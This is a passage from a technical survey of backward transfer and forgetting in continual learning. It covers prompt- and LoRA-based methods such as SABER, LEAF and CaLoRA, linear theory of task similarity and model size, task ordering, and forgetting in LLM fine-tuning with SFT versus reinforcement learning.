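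SABER-P, the version based on projection, selects prompts with tests much like CUBER's. When training on a task ends, it collects the gradients of the loss with respect to that task's prompt over many batches and stores their average and three main directions. When a new task arrives, SABER-P computes the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to each earlier prompt. It selects a prompt if at least 10% of this gradient's length lies within the three stored directions, on average, and if the new and old average gradients have a positive inner product. On T5-Large, one of the models tested, a prompt contains 10,240 numbers, so a random gradient would have only about 2% of its length in any three directions, well below the 10% threshold.

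SABER-L compares losses instead of gradients. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the two tasks' batch losses, which for lists of equal length is the average gap between the losses after sorting each list. SABER-L selects an earlier prompt if using it on both tasks reduces this distance by at least 0.2 compared with using no prompt. Suppose that without a prompt, every batch loss is 2 on the old task and 3 on the new one, and that with the earlier prompt, the losses are 0.5 and 1. The distance falls from 1 to 0.5, so SABER-L selects the prompt. But a prompt that halved every loss would also halve the distance, so a smaller distance does not necessarily mean that the tasks share knowledge.

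The two selection rules gave similar results. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* also reports projection scores for eight representative pairs of tasks. All five pairs above the 10% threshold had positive backward transfer, from +0.06 to +1.92 points, and all three below it had negative transfer. This is encouraging, though eight pairs are a small sample. The threshold also matters. In one setting, BWT was +2.1 at 10%, −0.8 at 1%, where SABER-P selects too many prompts, and +0.4 at 60%, where it selects too few.

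### Updating outside the protected directions

Let u be a selected prompt, U a matrix whose columns are its protected directions, and g the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to u. SABER makes the update

u ← u − η(I − UUᵀ)g

which removes everything that lies along the protected directions. U starts with the three directions from the task's own training, and SABER adds the direction of each update afterwards, so later updates cannot reverse it. The steps are small, with η = 0.001, compared with a learning rate of 0.3 for training a new prompt on T5-Large.

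According to the summary of *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, these updates guarantee "non-increasing loss". The proposition behind this guarantee covers the new task's loss when the model uses the earlier prompt, not the earlier task's own loss. For example, adjusting a film-review prompt with product reviews, in small enough steps, cannot increase the prompt's loss on product reviews but may increase its loss on film reviews.

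SABER-P's correlation test doesn't close this gap, because the update removes part of the gradient that the test examined. Suppose a prompt has two numbers and the protected direction is the first. The earlier task's average gradient is (3, −1) and the new task's is (2, 1). The prompt passes the test easily, since 89% of the new gradient's length lies along the protected direction and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. The projected gradient is (0, 1), whose inner product with the earlier gradient is −1. A small descent step with the projected gradient therefore raises the earlier task's loss, although one with the full gradient would have lowered it.

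### SABER's results

*Turning Back Without Forgetting* tests SABER on two sequences of fifteen language tasks each, Long Sequence and SuperNI. The table shows final performance followed by BWT for the first task order of each sequence. ProgPrompt and SHLPT are earlier methods that never change a prompt after its task ends. The SABER columns show the versions that keep a separate pool of earlier prompts.

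| Model and benchmark | ProgPrompt | SHLPT | SABER-P | SABER-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, Long Sequence | 75.4 / −0.12 | 77.4 / −0.29 | 80.5 / +1.76 | 80.1 / +2.13 |
| T5-Large, SuperNI | 38.8 / −0.27 | 43.9 / −0.11 | 45.5 / +1.86 | 46.1 / +1.90 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Long Sequence | 79.0 / −0.18 | 79.4 / −0.27 | 82.9 / +1.56 | 82.2 / +1.12 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SuperNI | 40.7 / −0.26 | 45.0 / −0.45 | 48.7 / +2.13 | 47.1 / +1.90 |
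| Qwen-3-4B, Long Sequence | 79.7 / −0.18 | 81.0 / −0.27 | 84.0 / +2.14 | not tested |

SABER has 36 results across both task orders and a second design with a shared prompt. They range from +0.12 to +3.12 points, and 32 are at least one point. These gains are roughly ten times CUBER's, though the models and tasks are very different. SuperNI has only about 100 test examples per task, so a single task's score is noisy, but noise alone would not produce 36 positive averages.

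Only part of SABER's advantage comes from backward transfer. On Long Sequence with T5-Large, SABER-P finished five points ahead of ProgPrompt, but it was already about three points ahead just after learning each task. Against SAPT, a stronger baseline that finished at 78.1, nearly all of SABER-P's 2.3-point lead came from changes in performance after each task was learned.

The ablations, which remove parts of the method, suggest that selecting the right prompts matters most. The table gives backward transfer (BWT) averaged over the two task orders.

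| Version | T5-Large, Long Sequence | T5-Large, SuperNI | LLaMA-2-7B, Long Sequence | LLaMA-2-7B, SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SABER-P | +1.95 | +2.09 | +1.75 | +2.05 |
| No protected directions | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.87 | −0.74 |
| No selection | −1.78 | −0.84 | −1.38 | −0.89 |
| Neither | −1.98 | −1.35 | −1.82 | −1.16 |

This is better evidence for the protected directions than the paper's comparisons of single task pairs, because the two tables of those comparisons give conflicting results for unrestricted updates. The change for IMDb after Amazon is −4.4 points in one table and +1.0 in the other, and for Yelp after Amazon it is −12.1 and +0.5. The paper uses the table with the negative results to argue that unrestricted updates fail even on related tasks, but in the other table they help five of the six pairs.

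SABER-P adds 34% to training time on T5-Large and 44% on LLaMA-2-7B, while SABER-L adds 45% and 37%. The ablations do not include a control that uses this extra time to train on the earlier tasks' own data.

### Inside or outside the earlier task's directions

CUBER improves an earlier task by changing weights inside the subspace that the task uses, while SABER avoids doing so. The two methods define that subspace differently. In CUBER, it contains the earlier task's inputs to a layer. If an input lies entirely within the subspace, weight changes outside it don't affect the layer's output for that input, so CUBER has to make changes inside it to improve the earlier task.

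SABER's protected subspace contains only the few directions in which the loss gradient was strongest. On T5-Large, it initially leaves 10,237 of the prompt's 10,240 directions open, and changes along them can still alter the model's predictions. In the ablations, updates restricted to the open directions made earlier tasks worse when SABER did not select which prompts to update. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* calls these updates "non-interfering", which is true only in that they avoid the protected directions.

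The two approaches probably also suit different sources of improvement. Moving inside the subspace helps most when training on the earlier task stopped too soon, so that following the gradient can still reduce its loss. After thorough training it is riskier, because the strongest gradient directions tend to be those where the loss has the highest curvature, and a poorly chosen change there increases the loss most.

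Estimation noise, by contrast, tends to be largest in the weight directions where the earlier task's data is least informative, as in the regression results with many weights. Another task's data can help most in those directions, provided both tasks need similar weight values there. This would explain how SABER can help an earlier task without following its main gradients, and it is consistent with SABER's small training sets, which have only about 1,000 examples per task or per class. Measuring the earlier tasks' training losses before and after SABER's updates would test this explanation, but nobody has done so.

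*Turning Back Without Forgetting* compares three kinds of update on six pairs of tasks. On average, updates outside the protected directions improved the earlier task by 2.2 points, unrestricted updates improved it by 0.7, and updates inside the protected directions made it worse by 0.7. One pair, COPA followed by BoolQ, accounted for 8 of the 12.9 total points gained by updating outside the protected directions, and without it the average gain would be about one point. The comparison doesn't show whether CUBER's approach would work for prompts, because the updates inside the protected directions lacked CUBER's rule for stopping when gradients conflict.

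He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* that methods which place each new task's updates in directions that past tasks left unused overlook the directions that tasks share, and so suppress transfer between them. This criticism applies more to methods that protect everything an earlier task uses than to SABER, which protects very little.

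### Causal-aware LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a large model and adds the product BA of two small trainable matrices to some of its weight matrices. In *Turning the Tables*, Li, Ye and Qin (2025) observe that some LoRA parameters have little effect on performance. Their method, causal-aware LoRA (CaLoRA), uses counterfactual reasoning to estimate each parameter's causal effect, or how the result would differ if the parameter were different. It then measures how far the new task's gradient projects onto earlier tasks' directions and how similar the gradients are. CaLoRA combines these quantities to adjust the new task's gradient.

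CaLoRA changes how the current adapter learns so that this learning also helps earlier tasks, whereas SABER goes back and refines a finished task's own component. Li, Ye and Qin report positive backward transfer without replay. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* takes both its benchmarks from their work but doesn't compare against CaLoRA, so it doesn't show which method gains more.

CaLoRA depends on identifying the parameters that matter, which can be hard. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) reports that, on a sequence of five tasks, training the 10% of parameters in B with the largest gradients led to more forgetting than training a random 10%, in all seven repetitions. Gradients also cannot rank the parameters in A at the start of training. B begins at zero, so changing A doesn't affect the output, and every parameter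 in A gets an importance of zero. CaLoRA uses counterfactual attribution, so the comparison doesn't refute it, but a random selection of equal size would be a useful control.

Most LoRA methods still aim only to reduce forgetting. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) ranks methods by how far their BWT falls below zero. Its own method, SOAR, had the least forgetting on all three models tested, but on SuperNI it removed only 31–43% of the forgetting left by the strongest baseline. SABER has an easier starting point because each task has its own prompt. Leaving earlier prompts unchanged already gives a BWT of about zero.

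### LEAF: retraining one task on its own data

LEAF, a method by Wong, Koh and Dobbie, stores data from only one chosen task, keeping its entire training set. Each task uses only part of the network, recorded in a mask. To choose that part, LEAF learns a score for every weight and selects the top 10% or 30% in each layer, depending on the benchmark. A new task can reuse weights from earlier tasks but cannot change them.

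After each new task, LEAF computes two gradients, one through the chosen task's mask and one through the combined masks of all other tasks. It measures the Wasserstein distance between them and treats a sustained shift as a sign that the network has learned something new. LEAF then retrains the chosen task's mask on the stored data so that the task can use weights trained on later tasks.

The table shows the change in the first task's accuracy, averaged over all later stages. The last column compares LEAF's average accuracy over all tasks with WSN's, the masking method LEAF builds on.

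| Benchmark | CUBER | LEAF | LEAF's lead over WSN, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | +0.34 | +0.95 | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 related groups | +0.40 | +2.44 | +0.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | +0.38 | +3.99 | +0.10 |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | +1.07 | +4.51 | +0.11 |
| 5-Datasets | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.06 |

LEAF's gains are much larger than CUBER's on four benchmarks, but only one task benefits. A gain of four points on one of forty tasks adds 0.1 points to the average. Wong and colleagues report some of these numbers inconsistently. Their text gives the MiniImageNet gain as 5.21 points, but both tables give 4.51.

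With all the data stored, the first task's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 78.0% to 79.2%. With only 20% stored, it fell to 74.4%, and accuracy also fell on the other three benchmarks in this test. Wong and colleagues suggest that the mask overfits when it has few examples. LEAF therefore works best where keeping the data is acceptable, but someone who has kept it could also retrain the task.

The test for a sustained shift mattered less. Without it, LEAF retrained the mask after every new task, and the gain was only 0.2 to 0.7 points smaller, which is comparable to the variation between runs. When Wong and colleagues chose different tasks from the twenty related groups, the first four gained 1.7 to 3.0 points, while accuracy on tasks from the middle and end stayed exactly the same. They suggest that later tasks had already benefited from earlier ones. But the result would also be the same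 if the detector never triggered and the masks for these tasks were never retrained.

Retraining the chosen task could also lower accuracy on later tasks, because LEAF unfreezes every weight in the chosen task's mask, including any that later tasks reuse. The average accuracies show no sign of serious damage.

### What each method stores

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | What it can change later |
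|---|---|---|
| CUBER | Input directions, scaling matrices and a shortened gradient for each task | Shared weights |
| SABER-P | Prompts, protected directions and average gradients | Selected earlier prompts |
| SABER-L | Prompts, protected directions and batch losses | Selected earlier prompts |
| LEAF | A mask for each task and all training data for one | The chosen task's mask and weights |

CUBER saves space by discarding the near-zero entries of each gradient. On Split CIFAR-100, it took 1.9 times as long to train as Gradient Projection Memory, while TRGP took 1.7 times as long. Wong and colleagues found that CUBER was the slowest method they tested and that it needed the most memory on the larger of their two networks.

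SABER-L's selection records take 4 KB per task, compared with 160 KB for SABER-P. Total storage differs less proportionally, because both versions also need the protected directions, which on T5-Large take about 120 KB per task at the start and more after each update. CaLoRA keeps no old examples, but it must store some information about earlier gradients to compare them with new ones.

SABER and LEAF need each test example's task label to select the right prompt or mask. CUBER also needs the label on the three photograph benchmarks, where each task has its own output layer. On the shuffled digits, all tasks share one output layer, and Lin and colleagues give the model no task label. But CUBER's scaling matrices are task-specific, and Lin and colleagues do not explain how to choose among them without a label.

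## How task similarity and model size change the effect on earlier tasks

If training on task B does nothing to protect task A, whether performance on A improves depends on how much the model still had to learn about A and how similar the two tasks' solutions are. In linear regression, both quantities have exact formulas, which also show how the effect on A changes with model size.

### The nearest solution for B

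Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, study a model with p weights whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each task has n training examples with random inputs, and p is larger than n, so many weight settings fit a task's examples perfectly. Let w_A and w_B be the weights that generate the correct outputs for tasks A and B. Training on A starts with every weight at zero, and training on B starts from the weights learned on A.

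In a linear model, every gradient is a linear combination of the current examples' inputs, so training on B moves the weights only within the span of B's n inputs. Of all the weight settings that fit B exactly, training ends at the one closest to the starting point.

Forgetting here is the rise in A's error on new examples, so a negative value means that A improved. The error equals the squared distance between the model's weights and w_A. With r = 1 − n/p, and noise of variance σ² in the training outputs, the expected forgetting is

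(r² − r)‖w_A‖² + (n/p)‖w_B − w_A‖² + nrσ²/(p − n − 1)

Only the first term is negative. Without noise, the same result takes a simpler form:

A's error after B = r × (A's error before B) + (n/p) × ‖w_B − w_A‖²

B's examples cover a fraction n/p of all directions. Training on B sets the weights along those directions to B's correct values, so A's error there then depends only on the difference between the two tasks' correct weights. The rest of A's error does not change. Training on B therefore reduces A's error if B's correct weights are closer to A's than the model's weights were after training on A, which means ‖w_B − w_A‖² is smaller than A's error before B, r‖w_A‖².

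Suppose n = 50, p = 200 and ‖w_A‖² = 1. A's error is 0.75 before training on B. If the squared distance between the tasks is 0.5, A's error after training on B falls to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.69. A's error would rise if the squared distance were above 0.75. When w_A and w_B have the same length, A improves only if the cosine between them is more than 0.625. A larger model lowers the required cosine, but never below 0.5, so training on B still raises A's error when the tasks have only a weak positive relation.

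Task A's fifty examples left 150 of the 200 directions undetermined, and task B's examples supplied information about some of them. This gain cannot come from finishing incomplete training on A, because A's training loss was already zero before training on B began. GEM's gain after one pass may have come from finishing incomplete training.

Noise makes improvement harder. With σ² = 0.5 in the same example, the squared distance must be below about 0.25 for training on B to improve A. Above about σ² = 0.75, even a second task with identical correct weights makes A worse on average, because the model fits the noise in B's outputs exactly. In the example of the two clinics, by contrast, pooling the observations from identical tasks always reduced the error.

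### The same tasks in models of different sizes

The table shows the formula's results for models of four sizes, with 50 examples per task, no noise, and correct weights of length 1 for both tasks. A model with every weight at zero has an error of 1.

| Weights | A's error before B | After B, squared distance 0 | After B, squared distance 0.5 | After B, squared distance 2 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
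| 60 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

When the squared distance between tasks A and B is 0.5, training on B increases the error on A in the model with 60 weights, makes no difference with 100 and reduces it with 200. The 60-weight model had learned A better, so training on B could undo more of what it had learned. Even after this forgetting, it has the lowest final error on A, 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the 200-weight model, which has positive backward transfer.

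If B has more examples than the model has weights, B's data determines every weight. A's expected error then rises by the full ‖w_B − w_A‖², which is zero only if the two tasks are identical.

In very large models both the gains and the losses vanish, but the last row shows that the model with 1,000 weights had learned almost nothing about task A, so it had little to forget. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point, noting that in the limit the model does no better than one that always predicts zero.

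Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, avoid the problem by modelling the data differently. Their inputs are many noisy mixtures of a few hidden features, as the pixels of a photograph might be. Extra inputs give more evidence about the same hidden features, so a large model can still learn A. B has the same labels as A but randomly rotated inputs. Goldfarb and Hand prove that the error on A stays low after training on B if there are many more examples (n) than hidden features and many more weights (p) than examples. The model forgets a fraction of what it first learned about A that is at most roughly proportional to √(n/p).

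The constants in the proof are large. The bound guarantees that the model still beats a constant prediction of zero on A after training on B only when there are over 9,000 weights per example and over 5,000 examples per hidden feature. The result is therefore best read as showing only the direction of the effect. Because the bound is an upper limit on forgetting, it doesn't show whether performance on A could improve.

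### Similar inputs and similar rules

Goldfarb and colleagues also rotate task A's inputs to create task B, but they vary the fraction α of the space that the rotation affects. The tasks are identical at α = 0 and as different as possible at α = 1. In a model with far more weights than the data needs, the worst-case expected forgetting, suitably scaled, is α²(1 − α)², which is highest at α = ½. When the model has only just enough weights to fit the data, it is 2α, so less similar tasks always cause more forgetting.

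A case with one training example per task shows where the peak comes from. Both inputs have length 1, the cosine between them is c, and the correct output for both is 1. After training on A, the model's output for B's input is c. Training on B adds the missing 1 − c, which shifts the output for A's input by c(1 − c) and gives a squared error on A of c²(1 − c)². This error is zero when the inputs are identical, because B needs no correction, and when they are perpendicular, because the correction does not affect A. It peaks between these cases, at 0.0625 when c = ½.

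In a space with many dimensions, c is close to 1 − α, which gives the formula for large models. With only two dimensions, a full random rotation often leaves the inputs overlapping or even reverses them (c = −1), which makes the squared error 4. Small models have trouble with dissimilar tasks because they have no unused directions for a new task.

For two tasks, the formula from Lin and colleagues has no such peak, since forgetting always rises with the distance between w_A and w_B. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues vary the rule that turns inputs into outputs, while the other result comes from varying the inputs.

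Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, varies both in one linear model. Each task generates its inputs and its correct outputs from the same few hidden variables. The correlation between the two tasks' ways of generating inputs is ρ_a, and the correlation between their ways of generating outputs is ρ_b. As a multiple of an untrained model's error, A's error after training on B is

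ρ_a²(ρ_a² − 2ρ_aρ_b + 1)

| Input similarity ρ_a | Output similarity ρ_b = 0 | ρ_b = 0.5 | ρ_b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The values in the right-hand column follow the same curve as in the one-example case. Error on A is highest when familiar inputs need unrelated outputs, at twice the error of an untrained model. New inputs that need familiar outputs do little harm to performance on A.

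Even similar inputs are harmless if the tasks rely on different parts of them. Suppose task A is to recognise poisonous mushrooms by the colour of their caps. If B uses the same colours with the opposite meaning, the tasks conflict severely. If B depends on the shape of the stem, the photographs may look just as similar and yet cause much less trouble. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, express this for very wide networks as

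forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

where γ_RF measures how much the tasks' rules depend on features that both tasks share, and γ_rule measures how far the rules agree on those features. The overall overlap between the inputs had no effect on forgetting of the first task once these two quantities were known. This is a reason to distrust any measure of task similarity that looks only at inputs.

Shan and colleagues find a different problem when each task has its own output layer. If the tasks are dissimilar and the network is fairly small for the amount of data, making the smallest possible change to the shared layers preserves performance on A perfectly, so backward transfer is zero, but the network fits B's training examples without generalising to new ones.

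These theories of inputs and rules start from a model with zero error on A, measured on training data or with unlimited data. They can explain differences in harm but not improvement, because the error can't fall below zero. The sign of backward transfer depends on the error on new examples after training on limited data.

### Predictions tested in neural networks

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
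| With two tasks, more similar rules cause less forgetting | Lin and colleagues: decide whether a digit belongs to a given set, with sets that overlap to varying degrees | Forgetting fell as the overlap grew |
| With four tasks, more similarity between the first two can increase forgetting | Lin and colleagues: same kind of task | Forgetting rose with the overlap |
| In large models, partly similar inputs cause the most forgetting | Goldfarb and colleagues: shuffle a central square of pixels, 400 units per layer | Worst when the square was about 16–24 pixels wide, out of 28 |
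| In small models, the most dissimilar inputs are worst | Goldfarb and colleagues: same test, 20 or 40 units per layer | Partial and full shuffling were about equally bad |
| New outputs for familiar inputs do more damage than new inputs | Hiratani: shuffled digits with hidden variables | Shuffling did little harm, while changing the outputs pushed retention below chance |

The agreement is good, though most of these tests use small networks and handwritten digits. In the first test, tasks without overlap are opposites rather than unrelated. If A's set is the digits 0 to 4 and B's is 5 to 9, every correct answer reverses. The point at which harm turns into improvement is harder to test, because a deep network has no single set of correct weights from which to measure the distance between tasks.

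The four-task result arises because forgetting is measured from the score the network first reaches on each task. If the second task resembles the first, the network reaches a better first score on it, so its score has further to fall. In the formula, similarity between any two tasks always lowers the average final error, even when it raises forgetting. Lin and colleagues present the result as general for their four-task example, but it follows from their formula only for smaller models, those with fewer than about 2.6 weights per training example.

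Deep networks depart from the linear theory most clearly on the benefits of size. Unlike a linear model, which has fixed features, a deep network can change its features during training. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied how much the features changed in networks of different widths. On Split CIFAR-10, extra width reduced forgetting only if it also made the features change less. When wide networks kept learning new features at the full rate, they forgot about as much as narrower ones.

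Earlier experiments disagreed about whether wide networks forget less. One group found that they do, and another found that longer training removed the advantage. Graldi and colleagues repeated the second experiment and found that longer training moved the network further from the fixed-feature regime, which helps to explain the disagreement.

When networks were trained on all the data together, more feature learning was always better. In sequential training, final accuracy was best at roughly a tenth of the full feature-learning setting, and forgetting rose sharply beyond that. Strong feature learning helped only when the tasks were very similar. The linear theory is therefore a reasonable guide to large networks whose features barely change, but a poor guide to networks that learn new features for each task.

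### Tasks built from shared parts

In principle, related tasks can improve one another whatever the model. Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, derive error bounds for tasks whose examples are transformations of one another, and show that backward transfer can help improve performance as tasks accumulate. The theory assumes a learner that can find what the tasks have in common, which ordinary training on the latest task does not guarantee.

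The recurrent networks that Shan and colleagues trained on compositional neuroscience tasks in 2025 are designed to reuse weights for the phases that tasks share, while a separate model identifies which phase is under way. Suppose one task requires a response towards a stimulus and the next requires a response away from it. Training on the second task can improve the shared weights for watching the stimulus, but it cannot overwrite the weights for the first task's response because the two responses use separate weights.

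This arrangement shares weights where the rules agree and separates them where they conflict, consistent with the theory of inputs and rules. With it, performance on the first task kept improving after an early switch to a task that shared phases, and this held for three random seeds per task order. Unlike the gain in the linear model, this improvement could come from removing leftover training error.

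The orthogonal-projection baseline showed no such gain, but projection may not be the only reason. The baseline was also an ordinary recurrent network, with about twice as many trainable weights as the phase-based network and no separate weights for each phase. Adding projection to the phase-based network would show how much of the gain projection removes.

The phase-based network had no penalty or projection, but its separate weights strongly protected earlier tasks, so this result is also not evidence about unprotected training in general. In the main experiments, which trained longer on each task, an ordinary recurrent network without protection quickly forgot its earlier tasks, and elastic weight consolidation did not prevent the forgetting.

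### Task order

Lin and colleagues show that, in the linear theory, if one task differs from all the others, forgetting is lowest when that task comes in the first half of the sequence but not first. If there are two kinds of task in equal numbers, alternating between them gives the least forgetting in sequences of four or six tasks. Experiments with networks trained on digits agreed with both results.

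In that theory, however, alternating gives the same average final error as any other order when both kinds of task are equally common and their correct weights have the same length. Alternating lowers the forgetting score partly by making scores worse when tasks are first learned.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, look at final performance instead, using a linear model that also allows for similarity between inputs. They conclude that tasks should be ordered from least to most typical, and that dissimilar tasks should be next to each other. Both rules improved final performance in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To estimate similarity, they tested how well a network trained on one task performed on another without further training. This requires samples from every task in advance, which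 are unavailable in many applications of sequential learning.

Placing dissimilar tasks next to each other is a useful heuristic, but a random order is safer in the worst case. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) always chose the next task to be as different as possible from the current one. This reduced average loss faster than a random order, both on synthetic regression and when training only an output layer on CIFAR-100. But they also prove that such an order can fail catastrophically if each task appears only once, while the average loss under a random order is guaranteed to fall as the number of tasks grows.

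The linear theory also implies that recent tasks influence the current one more than older tasks do, so Lin and colleagues modified TRGP to give more weight to recent related tasks. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.3% and BWT from −0.9 to +0.13. Nearly all of the gain came from less forgetting, although the theory behind the change concerns forward transfer. Average accuracy just after learning each task hardly changed.

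### Detecting negative transfer

A learner can rarely predict whether two tasks will help or harm each other, and it doesn't have the correct weights for the linear formula. GEM and CUBER instead compare gradients to detect harm to earlier tasks. Old knowledge can also interfere with learning a new task.

*Detect, Decide, Unlearn* (Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh, 2026) addresses this second problem with a method called DEDUCE. It tests for negative transfer either by estimating a bound on how well old knowledge will transfer or by checking for conflicts between gradients. If it finds any, it removes some outdated knowledge before training on the new task. A second component periodically frees capacity across the network. The paper reports average accuracy gains of up to 4.55% over the strongest existing methods.

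Deliberate unlearning is almost the opposite of protecting old weights. It could lower performance on earlier tasks if they still depend on the discarded knowledge, but it could also make room for features that help those tasks later. A gain in average accuracy cannot distinguish these effects, because it could come entirely from better learning of new tasks.

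## Backward transfer in large pretrained models and agents

A large pretrained model already has many general abilities before it learns the first task in a sequence. Further training can therefore change these abilities as well as its performance on earlier tasks. Backward transfer usually refers only to effects on tasks in the sequence. Changes in general abilities are measured against the original model.

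### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a language model on more raw text, often one domain after another. *TFGN* (2026) describes a method that keeps no old text and steers each domain's updates into directions that interfere little with earlier ones. It measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Training on Python code clearly improved predictions on JavaScript and mathematical text before the model had trained on either, so learning one domain can evidently help with another. Yet backward transfer (BWT) was about zero. As with other projection methods, keeping updates away from earlier domains probably prevented later training from improving them as well as from harming them.

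*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) trained Llama2-7B on twelve domains in sequence, moving gradually closer to a target domain of AI research, and found that perplexity was often a misleading measure of the model's knowledge. An improvement in perplexity on an earlier domain would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned more about it.

Question-answering tests show clear losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measured forgetting in Qwen2.5 models after continued pretraining on code. Total forgetting was 6.8 for the model with 3 billion weights, 7.6 for 7 billion, 8.0 for 14 billion and 6.4 for 32 billion, so larger models did not reliably forget less. Even mathematics, which training on code might be expected to help, had forgetting scores between 3.8 and 7.8. The study counts losses and gains separately, so gains are not subtracted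 from these figures.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the answers supplied with the training data more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Both methods updated all the model's weights on seven question-answering datasets in sequence, from school science to questions about simple rendered scenes, without replay.

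After SFT, accuracy on the seven tasks ended an average of 10.4 points below each task's best score, compared with 2.3 points after GRPO, a common RL method. Final accuracy was 54.0% with SFT, 60.0% with GRPO and 62.9% with joint SFT on all seven tasks. A text-only model trained on mathematics problems and medical exam questions showed the same pattern in both task orders. Because final accuracy can't exceed a task's best score, this measure can show that RL caused less forgetting but not whether any earlier task improved.

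GRPO also learned some tasks less well. On questions about pathology images it reached 41.3%, while SFT reached 62.2%.

Researchers disagree about why RL forgets less. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes it to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates. Training on these mostly shifts probability among answers the model was already fairly likely to give, so the model's KL divergence from its original version (a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved) stays small. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with SFT than with RL across several tasks and models, and it too stresses on-policy data. Self-distillation fine-tuning fits this view. As *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes it, a copy of the model that is given a demonstration supervises the model's own answers, and this reduces forgetting without an explicit reward.

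The KL explanation doesn't fit every result. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model retained more than the SFT model even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. The two methods did similar damage when the model had adapted only a little to the new task, but SFT became more disruptive as adaptation increased.

Lai and colleagues propose that RL forgets less because it updates selectively. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and if all of them earn the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the weight update. SFT trains the model towards the supplied answer even when the model already gets the question right or is far from being able to. This is plausible, but one of their experiments counts against part of it. Removing the questions that the model never answered correctly should have prevented some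 updates that harm earlier tasks, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

Training settings may affect forgetting as much as the choice between SFT and RL. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and much smaller batches for SFT than for RL. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and points out that some earlier studies used fixed training recipes or chose the learning rate by the score on the new task alone. A fair comparison would tune both methods for retention at the same level of new-task performance.

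Models trained with RL can also forget within a single task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems from the training set. The model kept learning to solve new problems, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others, which offset much of the gain. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

Positive BWT on language tasks has come mainly from methods designed to produce it, such as SABER and causal-aware LoRA. With ordinary sequential prompt tuning, BWT is usually negative. *GRID* (2025) found the least forgetting when tasks were ordered from hard to easy, but BWT was still below zero.

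### Lost skill or changed output format

A model can appear to lose an ability because it has started answering differently. Lai and colleagues tested their models with two prompts, one asking for reasoning before the answer and one asking for the answer directly. The table gives accuracy with each prompt, in that order. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture.

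| Model after seven tasks | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 47.5% / 40.0% | 86.6% / 82.2% |
| SFT | 30.6% / 30.1% | 81.4% / 81.5% |
| GRPO | 48.3% / 42.2% | 88.5% / 84.0% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 45.2% / 42.3% | 74.2% / 87.6% |
| ReMax, another RL method | 35.4% / 41.0% | 85.2% / 87.2% |

GRPO without the KL penalty lost 12.4 points on POPE with the reasoning prompt and gained 5.4 with the direct prompt. The weights were identical in both tests, so whether this counts as forgetting or improvement depends only on the prompt. ReMax shows the same reversal on MMLU-Pro, where it lost 12.1 points with one prompt and gained 1.0 with the other.

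Output format explains only part of the loss. SFT lost 16.9 points on MMLU-Pro with the reasoning prompt and 9.9 with the direct one, so about seven points of the loss come from the model no longer benefiting from the request to reason, and about ten occur even without that request. Joint SFT on all seven tasks lost 14.3 points with the reasoning prompt, so most of the loss does not depend on learning the tasks in sequence. GRPO with the penalty improved on the original model in all four columns, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. These gains may reflect improved earlier abilities, but they are small and reported without error bars.

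Format also affects scores on the trained tasks. GRPO ended at 38.4% on geometry when trained to reason first and at 23.8% when trained to answer directly, close to SFT's 20.2%. On photographs taken by blind people, the direct version did better, at 63.8% versus 51.8%. Comparing SFT with RL that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of training method and format.

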